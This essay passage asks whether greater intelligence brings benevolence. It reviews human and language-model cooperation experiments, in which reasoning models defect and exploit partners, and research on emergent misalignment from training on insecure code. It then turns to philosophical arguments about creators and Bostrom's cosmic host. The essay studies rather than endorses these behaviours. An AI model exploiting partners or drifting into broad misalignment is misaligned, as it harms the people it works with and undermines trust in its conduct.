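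If the more intelligent students had cared more about their partners, we would expect them to have cooperated more in the shorter matches too, where each act of cooperation helps a partner just as much. Proto and colleagues also surveyed the students, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, did raise cooperation, but the effect faded as the session went on. So a kinder temperament seems to have helped students start cooperating, and better foresight helped them continue.

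One forum post, *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, objected that Jones's sample contains only humans and so has no implications for AI or for intelligent aliens, who don't have our motivations. This is partly right, but any patient creature that wanted points, human or not, could calculate that 69 are worth more than 2. This gives some support to the idea that intelligent beings will learn to cooperate, but only with partners they expect to meet again, as with reciprocal altruism in animals.

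Intelligent beings may also cooperate less with partners they regard as inferior. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, including three of the same economists, reports a later experiment in which players were told about each other's intelligence. Disclosure reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. In one version of the battle of the sexes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. These results are less encouraging than the original ones and closer to our situation, because humanity would be the less able partner in any dealings with a superintelligence.

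### Whether reasoning makes AI systems selfish

Most AI systems that researchers now test in such games are large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. Earlier models usually answered immediately, while reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, which makes them much better at mathematics and planning. Comparing the two therefore looks like a test of how more thinking affects a mind's behavior.

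In the first part of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), a single model played a one-round, four-player public goods game 100 times under each condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it had to work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

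They then compared four pairs of models from different developers. The models played the two standard games and the dictator game, in which one player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

| Answering directly / reasoning first | Share given away in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 (OpenAI) | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
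| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking (Google) | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 (DeepSeek) | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, though only slightly less in Anthropic's. Li and Shirado also ran ten rounds with groups of four made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more because it took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups made up only of o1. The reverse happened at Warwick, where the better reasoners achieved the larger long-run gain. However, the Warwick students knew their chance of another round, while Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

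The dictator game comes closest to testing benevolence, since the partner is poor and can't give anything back. The reasoning models gave less in this game too, but by only 8 to 21 points. DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half its points here but cooperated only 3 times in 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. The two results are compatible if it was following a rule of equal shares, because both players in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma start with 100 points. Neither player needs help, so a low cooperation rate in that game is weak evidence that a model is indifferent to others.

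The models' goals are also unclear. The students at Warwick earned about £20 each, but a model has no use for points. It may treat the instructions as an exam question about how to play well, and game theory textbooks say that defecting is the correct answer in a single round. When GPT-4o broke the public goods decision into steps, it included "ensure self-interest" as one of them, although nobody had asked it to. If the models were treating the games as exam questions, the reasoning models became better at giving the textbook answer, and their values need not have changed.

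In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer game of 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and the researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. In each round, every copy also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that power. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which answers directly, contributed 18.7 tokens per round on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment of the same design. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and it gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its choices.

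In the same experiment, however, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort. Its average contribution was 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run and could be a fluke. At high effort o3-mini also punished more, and it earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if every copy had contributed nothing. All the reasoning models in the experiment came from OpenAI, so the results may partly reflect how one company trained its models in 2024 and early 2025.

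### Later models

Two preprints from 2026 cast doubt on a general link between reasoning and selfishness. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. He included two models both with and without extended thinking, which isolates the effect of thinking better than comparing different models does. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent of its choices without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 39.3 and 39.8 per cent. The collapse of cooperation in Li and Shirado's models therefore does not seem to be an inevitable effect of thinking longer.

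Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The identity of a model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. The models differed much less in their skill at coordinating and at anticipating an opponent.

The full range somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the smaller models played one another as well as simple programmed opponents, while the nine largest played only the programmed ones, once each. But the gap remains large among the small models that faced the same opponents. The preprint also gives a total of 51,906 trials, although its two sets of tests should add up to about 57,900.

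*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which six models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. Three of the models were older ones that answer directly, and three were reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). The reasoning models cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, and the older models in 43 per cent (GPT-4o) to 57 per cent (Claude 3.5). The reasoning models also adjusted sharply to their partners, cooperating 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent with one programmed to exploit them.

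De Melo and colleagues added a check called the harmony game, in which cooperating is always best for both the player and the partner. The older models still cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the reasoning models always did. So the older models often misunderstood the consequences of their choices, and we can't safely interpret their cooperation in other games as generosity. The two sets of models also differ in their training data, size and safety training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

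The newer models differed more clearly in the last round, when cooperating could no longer influence a partner's later choices. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude 4.6 always cooperated, although their overall cooperation rates were nearly the same (54 and 57 per cent). Gemini 3 cooperated if it had been told that its partner was cooperative. Otherwise, it was more likely to cooperate if pictures of the partner's face showed joy and regret at the appropriate moments.

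Affonso also found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in a final round, compared with the usual 10 to 20 per cent for people. He suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not have applied the logic of the last round. The first explanation would be closer to benevolence. Even then, the model may value fairness between partners, because it cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in less than 5 per cent after its opponent had defected. Cooperation that depends on the other party's contribution would be of little use to someone unable to contribute.

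The same model can also behave very differently from one experiment to the next. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous contributor in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and it cooperated 100 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026). In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent after its opponent had defected. Another Llama model in *The Memory Curse* went from 100 per cent cooperation to almost none and back to 99 per cent in the same game, depending on how many past rounds the researchers showed it. A score from one game therefore can't establish that a model has a standing disposition.

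### How values change with scale and training

Besides using games, researchers can study what a model values by having it choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether models' choices were consistent across many different scenarios. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If a model's preferences are consistent enough, researchers can represent them with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the model prefers. More capable models had more consistent preferences.

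This is some evidence that capable systems do more than repeat scattered opinions from their training text. But coherence means only that preferences fit together, whatever they are for. A miser who always ranks money above friends is as coherent as a philanthropist who does the opposite. If capability brings coherence, we should expect more capable minds to pursue their aims more consistently, which is desirable only if the aims are good.

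Other experiments change a model's behavior directly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had further trained models on one narrow task, writing computer code with security holes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the result and later work. The models became broadly misaligned, giving answers their developers did not intend to open-ended questions about power, harm and society that had nothing to do with code. They could still refuse a direct request for something harmful. Other researchers got the same effect by training models from several developers on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

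In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from narrow training varies from question to question. They could partly predict a model's later answers from its internal activity before that training, so what the model was like beforehand still matters.

Briefly training a model to write bad code presumably leaves it about as intelligent as before, but can greatly change its answers about power and harm. So at the levels of intelligence that researchers can test, equally intelligent models can behave quite differently, as we would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true. Someone who believes that intelligence eventually leads to morality can reply that present models are not intelligent enough to have discovered the moral truths, and no experiment on today's systems can refute that reply.

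If a narrow bad habit can spread through a model's conduct, a narrow good one might too, which may encourage people who build AI systems. The traits may occur together because models have learned from human writing, in which people who are careless about one kind of harm are often careless about others. A mind that had never read anything by humans might not link these traits.

### AI systems as a sample of minds

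AI systems are the first nonhuman minds whose stated values we can test at length. An experimenter can ask the same model a question a thousand times, erase its memory between trials, and change a single word to see whether the answer changes. Nobody could do this with a chimpanzee or an extraterrestrial. But 25 models may not count as 25 new cases to add to the single case of humanity.

The AI systems are not independent cases, though, because they all learned from much the same human writing, which includes a large literature on the prisoner's dilemma. When de Melo and colleagues asked for explanations, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 described their strategy as "tit-for-tat", the name game theorists use for copying a partner's last move. Developers had also trained all the systems to suit human users. Testing them can therefore show how much training alters an AI system's behavior, but it reveals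 very little about an intelligence that humans had no part in shaping.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information such a sample contains. If any two of *n* cases have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that shared text and similar training produce a correlation of 0.5 in how benevolent models are, compared with the whole range of possible minds. The 25 models are then worth about two independent cases. Testing more of them would hardly help, since even a million models would be worth no more than two. The figure of 0.5 is invented, and nobody can measure the real one without access to minds of other kinds.

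A large difference between models is more informative than an average would be. If models with so much in common range from almost never cooperating to cooperating most of the time, minds with less in common could presumably differ at least as much. That weakens any forecast that a distant intelligence will be kind because it is intelligent, and equally any forecast that it will be selfish. We can't infer from it which values are common among evolved species, because they weren't trained by developers as the models were.

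The results are more relevant to our own successors, if some of those are machines. Developers can evidently shape how a model treats others, but the disposition may not last from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3. These changes took only a few generations, in companies whose staff could test each model before releasing it. Posthuman machines might come thousands of generations later, and other machines might have designed most of those generations.

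## Inferring the values of unseen minds from what we observe

We can infer the motives of extraterrestrials or a creator only from what they have done or left undone, because we cannot test them in experimental games. An observation supports their benevolence only if it is more probable given benevolent minds than given indifferent or hostile ones.

### Why nobody has stopped us

The Charity Argument from Angels, which Cannon and others presented in 2008, starts from the observation that nobody has stopped humanity from advancing. The presenters allowed three explanations: advanced civilizations are improbable, they probably can't stop less advanced ones within their reach, or our progress indicates their minimum benevolence. The presenters compared humanity to an anthill in a back yard, which the owner could destroy at any time, and assumed that an advanced civilization could stop us as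 easily. They had already argued that such civilizations are probable, so they concluded that any within reach of us must be benevolent enough to have let us get this far.

The anthill example counts against the presenters' argument. Most people leave most anthills alone, but few do so out of concern for ants. They haven't noticed the anthill, or it isn't in their way. Someone who has never thought about the ants isn't benevolent toward them, even in the "entirely passive" sense the presenters allowed.

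Some invented numbers show how much we can learn from our progress:

| Civilizations able to stop us | Probability before | Chance that we advance unhindered | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None within reach | 40% | 100% | 45% |
| One that doesn't know about us | 20% | 100% | 23% |
| One that knows and is indifferent | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| One that knows and is benevolent | 10% | 95% | 11% |
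| One that knows and is hostile | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The benevolent civilization gets 95 per cent rather than 100 because it might have kept us from building nuclear weapons. The probability of a benevolent civilization rises by less than one percentage point, while that of a hostile one falls by about nine. Our progress is therefore fairly good evidence that no powerful hostile civilization is watching us, but very weak evidence that a benevolent one exists.

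If we knew that some civilization was watching us, we could cross out the first two rows, and benevolence would rise from 25 to 33 per cent. But the presenters left out the possibility that other civilizations don't know we exist, which deserves a large share of the probability. If the nearest civilization is 300 light-years away, as Sagan calculated, our earliest radio broadcasts won't reach it for nearly two centuries.

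Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) describes other reasons why a powerful being might leave us alone. If our world is a simulation, interference might defeat the simulation's purpose. Or the being might respect our freedom, like parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but won't inject the child with a serum that guarantees it. From inside the simulation, we couldn't tell whether the being held back out of respect for us or to avoid spoiling its data.

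Our survival is also subject to a selection effect. Only survivors can ask why nobody has destroyed them, so our survival is arguably no evidence about whether our neighbours exterminate others. But the argument from angels is about progress. A hostile civilization could have held us at the level of medieval farmers, who could still have wondered about their situation. Our having computers is therefore still evidence against neighbours who hold others back.

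Whether our survival is evidence against civilizations that exterminate others depends on a disputed question about probability. According to the self-indication assumption, which Bostrom summarizes, a person should treat her own existence as evidence for hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. A universe would contain more observers if its powerful civilizations spared weaker ones than if they killed them, so our existence would be evidence that they spare them. Many philosophers reject the assumption. Even if it is true, our existence doesn't distinguish benevolence from indifference, because an indifferent civilization with no use for our planet would also spare us.

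Cannon now regards the argument from angels as a weaker special case of his Compassion Argument. He says it appeals to compassion to explain why power is decentralized between civilizations. Distance would explain that at least as well, since two civilizations that can't reach each other will both keep their power whether or not they are compassionate.

### Hume's four hypotheses

A creator would be responsible for much more than leaving us alone, since it would have made the conditions we live in. David Hume considered what those conditions suggest about a creator in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). One of his characters, Philo, gives four hypotheses: the first cause or causes of the universe may be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between good and malice, or neither good nor malicious.

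Philo thinks the world is too mixed for its cause to be either perfectly good or perfectly malicious. We enjoy music and play, which we don't need in order to survive, but we also suffer agony from gout and toothache when the injury is slight or incurable. If good and malicious causes were fighting over the world, we would expect signs of the struggle, but the laws of nature work steadily and uniformly. That leaves a cause with "no more regard to good above ill, than to heat above cold", which Philo considers by far the most probable.

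*Skeptical Demonism* (Morriston 2014) makes this an explicit comparison of likelihoods. Morriston assumes a single creator with the greatest possible power and knowledge, who likes variety, and a world with regular laws and creatures that can feel pleasure and pain. He imagines three visitors who know all this but have not seen how the creatures fare. The first has learned that the creator is perfectly malicious, and is surprised by the sunsets, babies' smiles and Mozart. The second has learned that the creator is perfectly benevolent, and is surprised by the amount of misery. The third knows nothing about the creator's character and finds nothing surprising, since regular laws and sensitive bodies would produce some mixture of good and ill. Supposing that the creator is indifferent to creatures doesn't change his expectations.

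Morriston argues from this that the third visitor should accept neither perfect malice nor perfect benevolence. Suppose that indifference and perfect benevolence were initially equally probable, and that the mixture is ten times as probable given indifference as given perfect benevolence. Indifference is then ten times as probable as perfect benevolence, and since they can't both be true, the probability of perfect benevolence is at most about 9 per cent. The same calculation applies to perfect malice. It doesn't follow that the creator is indifferent, because the mixture might be even more probable given a creator who was partly kind and partly cruel. Morriston thinks it isn't clear that Hume accepted indifference, since elsewhere Philo says the evidence supports no definite conclusion.

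Cannon's creators are harder to test in this way because they aren't all-powerful. They organize worlds under laws that already exist, so they might be kind and still be unable to prevent all the suffering. This makes suffering easier to reconcile with their kindness than with that of the traditional God. But their power would have to be limited in just the ways that excuse them. A civilization able to make a world containing working brains could presumably have made toothache milder, or chosen not to make the world. Cannon claims only that the creators are more compassionate than we are, but most of us would hesitate to build a world in which children caught smallpox. Limited power could also be used to defend the hypothesis that the creators are cruel, since they might have been unable to keep pleasure out.

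### The evil-god challenge

Few people take a malicious creator seriously, and Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, asks believers to explain why. They usually answer that the world contains too much good for such a being to have made it. Law then asks why the amount of evil isn't an equally good reason to reject a perfectly good god. He thinks belief in a good god is about as unreasonable as belief in an evil one.

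Believers have worked out many explanations of why a good god would permit evil, and the challenge depends on reversing them to explain why an evil god would permit good. *The Devil's Advocate*, by Millican, did this in 1989, although Law found it only after a journal had accepted his own article. Millican imagines an all-powerful "Antigod" who values hatred and misery. Antigod would need creatures capable of both, living under stable laws, and friendly enough to one another to form mobs and armies. It would permit some happiness because envy depends on it, and some friendship so that people could lose friends. Believers often say that God had to risk people choosing hatred because love is worthless unless they choose it freely. Antigod would likewise have to risk people choosing love because it would want them to hate freely.

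Millican calls these explanations "unsubstantiated, gratuitous conjecture", but says they are no less plausible than the ones they imitate. They also show that we can infer little about a creator's values from the existence of life, because a creator would need a world with living minds in it whether it wanted to love us or torment us.

In *Meeting the evil god challenge*, the philosophers Ben Page and Max Baker-Hytch reply to Law on behalf of theism. They say his challenge fails unless the two gods match in three respects: the idea of an evil god must be as coherent as that of a good one, the evidence must support both about equally, and the excuses for both must be about equally plausible.

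Page and Baker-Hytch also question whether the world's goodness rules out an evil god as easily as Law supposes. A being who wanted above all to cause as much pain as possible would have made a "torture-world", and ours plainly isn't one. Nor is it the "bliss-world" that a god who wanted above all to give pleasure would have made, but most believers don't think God's only aim is to maximize pleasure. Page and Baker-Hytch are right about this, though it makes a creator's character harder to infer from its works, because the more aims a good god might have, the less definitely we can say what kind of world it would make.

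Page and Baker-Hytch mainly argue that a wholly evil ultimate being may be impossible. On an old view, badness is only the absence of a goodness that ought to be there. A bad knife is one that doesn't cut well, and nothing could consist of failure alone. They don't claim to be certain of this, but if the view has a 60 per cent chance of being true, a wholly evil god has at most a 40 per cent chance of existing, and no such limit applies to a good god. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge* (the same main title as Law's), tries to reverse the view by treating goodness as the absence of evil. Page and Baker-Hytch reply that this conflicts with ordinary language, in which we call a thing good when it does what it is supposed to do.

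Even if they are right, they have ruled out only one alternative. The creator could still be indifferent or somewhat cruel. Their account of goodness also covers more than kindness. Their examples include "good assassins", and a good assassin meets the standards of his trade without wishing anybody well. They would need a further argument to show that a creator who is perfect in this sense cares about its creatures.

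### Reasons hidden from us

Other believers, called skeptical theists, reply that we are in no position to judge what a good creator would permit. A small child at the dentist can't see why her parents are letting a stranger hurt her, but she would be foolish to conclude that they have no reason. Stephen Wykstra argues that if God exists, we should expect to miss many of the goods for which God permits suffering. Michael Bergmann adds that the goods and evils we know about may not be a representative sample of all there are.

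Millican points out that the comparison suits creators of limited power better than the traditional God. Parents take a child to the dentist because they can't give her healthy teeth by wishing, but an all-powerful god could. The child also has other evidence for trusting her parents, who have fed and comforted her every day of her life. If the first thing she knew about two adults was that they were holding her down in a chair, she would be right to be afraid.

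Morriston's "skeptical demonist" defends a perfectly malicious creator in the same way, arguing that its mind is so far beyond ours that we shouldn't expect to understand why it permits so much happiness. The creator may be saving us for an afterlife in which remembering happiness makes our misery worse. Anyone who appeals to hidden reasons to defend a good creator against the evidence has to accept the same defence of a malicious one.

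Morriston himself thinks they protect neither. A malicious creator hates happiness, which is a strong reason to expect less of it than we see. Some unknown fact might explain the happiness, but another might equally make it even more surprising. With no evidence about either, he thinks the unknowns cancel out. Suppose a shop's accounts show a loss of £1,000, but some receipts and bills are missing. The owner should be less sure of the exact figure, but £1,000 is still her best estimate unless she has reason to think more money is missing on one side than on the other.

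She would have such a reason if she knew that her clerk often mislaid receipts but never bills. The equivalent for a creator would be a record of past conduct that we could check. If it had explained some earlier disasters, and we had found that its explanations were true and its reasons kind, we could reasonably trust it about the rest. Morriston allows that believers may have other grounds for thinking God good, and such grounds would break the symmetry, but the mere possibility of a hidden good reason does not.

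Hendricks (2018) argues in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* that the amount of good in the world isn't a sound reason to reject an evil god, so Law's challenge fails at its first step. This may answer Law, but accepting it means giving up the happiness around us as evidence against a cruel creator, and anyone who wants to infer benevolence from the world needs that evidence.

### Whether we can predict such a mind at all

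Morriston's comparison assumes that we know roughly what a kind or a malicious creator would do. Several philosophers doubt this, and their doubts come closest to the strong form of the objection, that no evidence could ever tell us about such a mind. The dispute has mostly concerned the fine-tuning argument for God. Some physical constants seem to fall within the very narrow range that permits life. The physicist Luke Barnes estimates that, if there is no God, the chance of this is 1 in 10¹³⁶, and believers argue that God is a better explanation.

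*Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* (Donahue 2024) uses an example from poker to explain why improbability alone doesn't establish design. Any three particular hands are extremely improbable, but we suspect the dealer of cheating only when he deals himself something like three royal flushes, because we know that cheats want them. Likewise, to suspect that God made a universe because it contains life, we would need some idea of what God wants.

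Elliott Sober thinks we have no grounds for inferring the values of an unseen designer. In his view, the less a supposed designer resembles humans, the less we know about what it would design. Graham Oppy says it is unclear whether we can conclude much about a universe from the hypothesis alone that someone designed it. Neil Manson argues that God's mind is so unlike ours that we can't judge what God would create, or whether God would create anything. For all we know, such a mind would prefer a universe containing one iron atom. Manson adds that an all-powerful being has a bewildering number of options, such as making minds without bodies or keeping creatures alive by miracle under laws that would otherwise kill them.

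John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Barnes reply that this proves too much. Suppose the stars moved one night to spell out the Nicene Creed, the ancient summary of Christian belief. Anybody would take this as evidence for God. But if God's mind were beyond all prediction, we couldn't say that God was any more likely than chance to rearrange the stars, so the message wouldn't count as evidence. Manson answers that he can doubt one claim about God's mind without doubting them all. Donahue thinks that depends on why Manson doubts it. If the reason is that God is utterly unlike us, it applies to messages in the stars as much as to physical constants.

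The reply succeeds against the claim that we can know nothing. But a creed written in the stars would be much better evidence of a mind than of benevolence, because a creator who enjoyed deceiving people could write the same creed. Donahue also lists the possibility that prayer always healed the sick. That would be better evidence of the creator's attitude, since it would do people good.

Donahue concludes that the reply defeats total scepticism but supplies no probability. Even if the probability of a life-permitting universe given God is not *unknowable*, it could still be unknown, and it could be very small. He thinks that critics such as Sober and Oppy may be making only the weak form of the objection, which is that nobody has given a good reason to think otherwise. Only a positive argument can answer that objection.

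Believers also can't avoid the difficulty by building the motive into the hypothesis. If there is a god *who wants life*, we should expect a universe with life. But the probability of such a god is the probability that there is a god multiplied by the probability that a god would want life, and we still don't know the second probability. Similarly, assuming "a benevolent creator" makes kindness easy to predict, but we still don't know how probable such a creator was in the first place.

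### The argument from the value of life

Donahue's positive argument adapts one by Michael Rota. If living, thinking beings are objectively valuable, any designer has a powerful reason to make a universe that permits them, so the chance that a designer would choose life is at least not negligible. We can see no comparable reason to make a universe with three iron atoms. Without such a difference in value, life would be no more special than any other outcome, because any set of constants is exactly right for something, such as Philip Goff's example of a universe with precisely 10⁸⁰ neutrons.

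Donahue's argument works even with very low probabilities. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that anything is objectively valuable and, if something is, a one in a billion chance that a designer would choose life. The combined chance is 1 in 10¹⁸, still 10¹¹⁸ times Barnes's figure for chance.

That margin makes the argument strong for fine-tuning, but it doesn't help with benevolence. To infer benevolence, we have to compare a benevolent creator with an indifferent, curious or cruel one, and none of these is as improbable as 1 in 10¹³⁶. If the chance that a designer would act on the value of life were 1 in 10¹⁸, almost any designer would have had some other motive. To conclude that a creator was probably benevolent, we would need a substantial probability, which Donahue doesn't try to provide.

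Donahue considers the objection that a cosmic mind might have odd tastes, such as a fondness for iron atoms, and admits that it is hard to say exactly where this goes wrong. He answers with another thought experiment. If we found the first thousand digits of π in the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, we would infer that an intelligence had put them there. We wouldn't worry that a cosmic mind might not care about mathematics, and he thinks this is because π, like life, is objectively significant.

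The comparison is weaker than it looks. The digits of π make a good signal because any mathematician would recognize them and a sender with any motive could use them. We would learn that the sender knew some mathematics and probably wanted somebody to notice, but not that it cared about what is valuable. A designer might also see that life is valuable and not be moved by it, which is the same gap between moral truth and motivation that is a problem for the convergence argument.

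Paul Draper raises the possibility that the value of our universe is negative, given how much animals suffered before humans existed. A designer moved by value would then have had reason not to make it. Donahue replies that we can't add up the value of the whole universe, most of which we have never seen, and that his argument requires only that the balance *may* be favourable. This is enough to sustain the fine-tuning argument, but someone who can't tell whether the world is good on balance can't use its goodness as evidence that a good being made it.

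### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom tries to work out what unseen minds would want from us without first settling their values. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entity or group has preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in several ways. We may be living in a simulation, the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilizations, or there may be many universes.

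The host might have norms, as clubs and countries do. Its members might share values because enlightened minds agree, or because advanced societies all develop in the same direction. They might also be mostly AI systems that diverged from their makers' intentions, all in the same way. Or they might have different values and keep the peace by negotiating or by predicting one another's choices. The host could be harmonious in any of these cases, but we would have reason to hope it was kind in only some of them.

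Bostrom advises us to be humble and to make sure that any superintelligence we build is a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates and respects the host's norms. He compares our position to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who want the window open. The advice is sensible because hosts with very different values, whether selfish or generous, would all prefer a cooperative newcomer. For the same reason, we can't infer the host's values from the advice.

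How the host would treat us depends on whose interests its norms protect. Bostrom mentions several ways it might divide influence, including one vote for each person, one for each civilization, or one for each joule of free energy. Under the last, humanity would have almost no influence. He says we shouldn't insist on the arrangement that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order is different. He also suggests that it may be technically easier to make a superintelligence agreeable to the host than to align it fully with human wishes, so the outcome might suit the host but not us.

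Bostrom's draft contains many arguments about what a host might want and almost no observations of what one has done. He explains why a host might leave whole regions alone, and such a region could look just like one in a universe without a host. He leans toward thinking the host would dislike delays that might stop us from ever building superintelligence, but finds it very unclear whether an earlier or a later superintelligence would have the character the host prefers.

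Cannon (2024), in *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, took Bostrom's draft as further evidence that people can't consistently expect to merge with AI while remaining atheists about whatever "functions as God". Bostrom has come close to Cannon's view that superhuman minds probably exist already, but not to his view that they are compassionate. Bostrom mentions benevolent concern as only one reason why the host might care what we do. Another reason, which doesn't require the host to care about our welfare, is that one member might want us to behave in a certain way because a second member will study our behaviour before deciding how to deal with the first.
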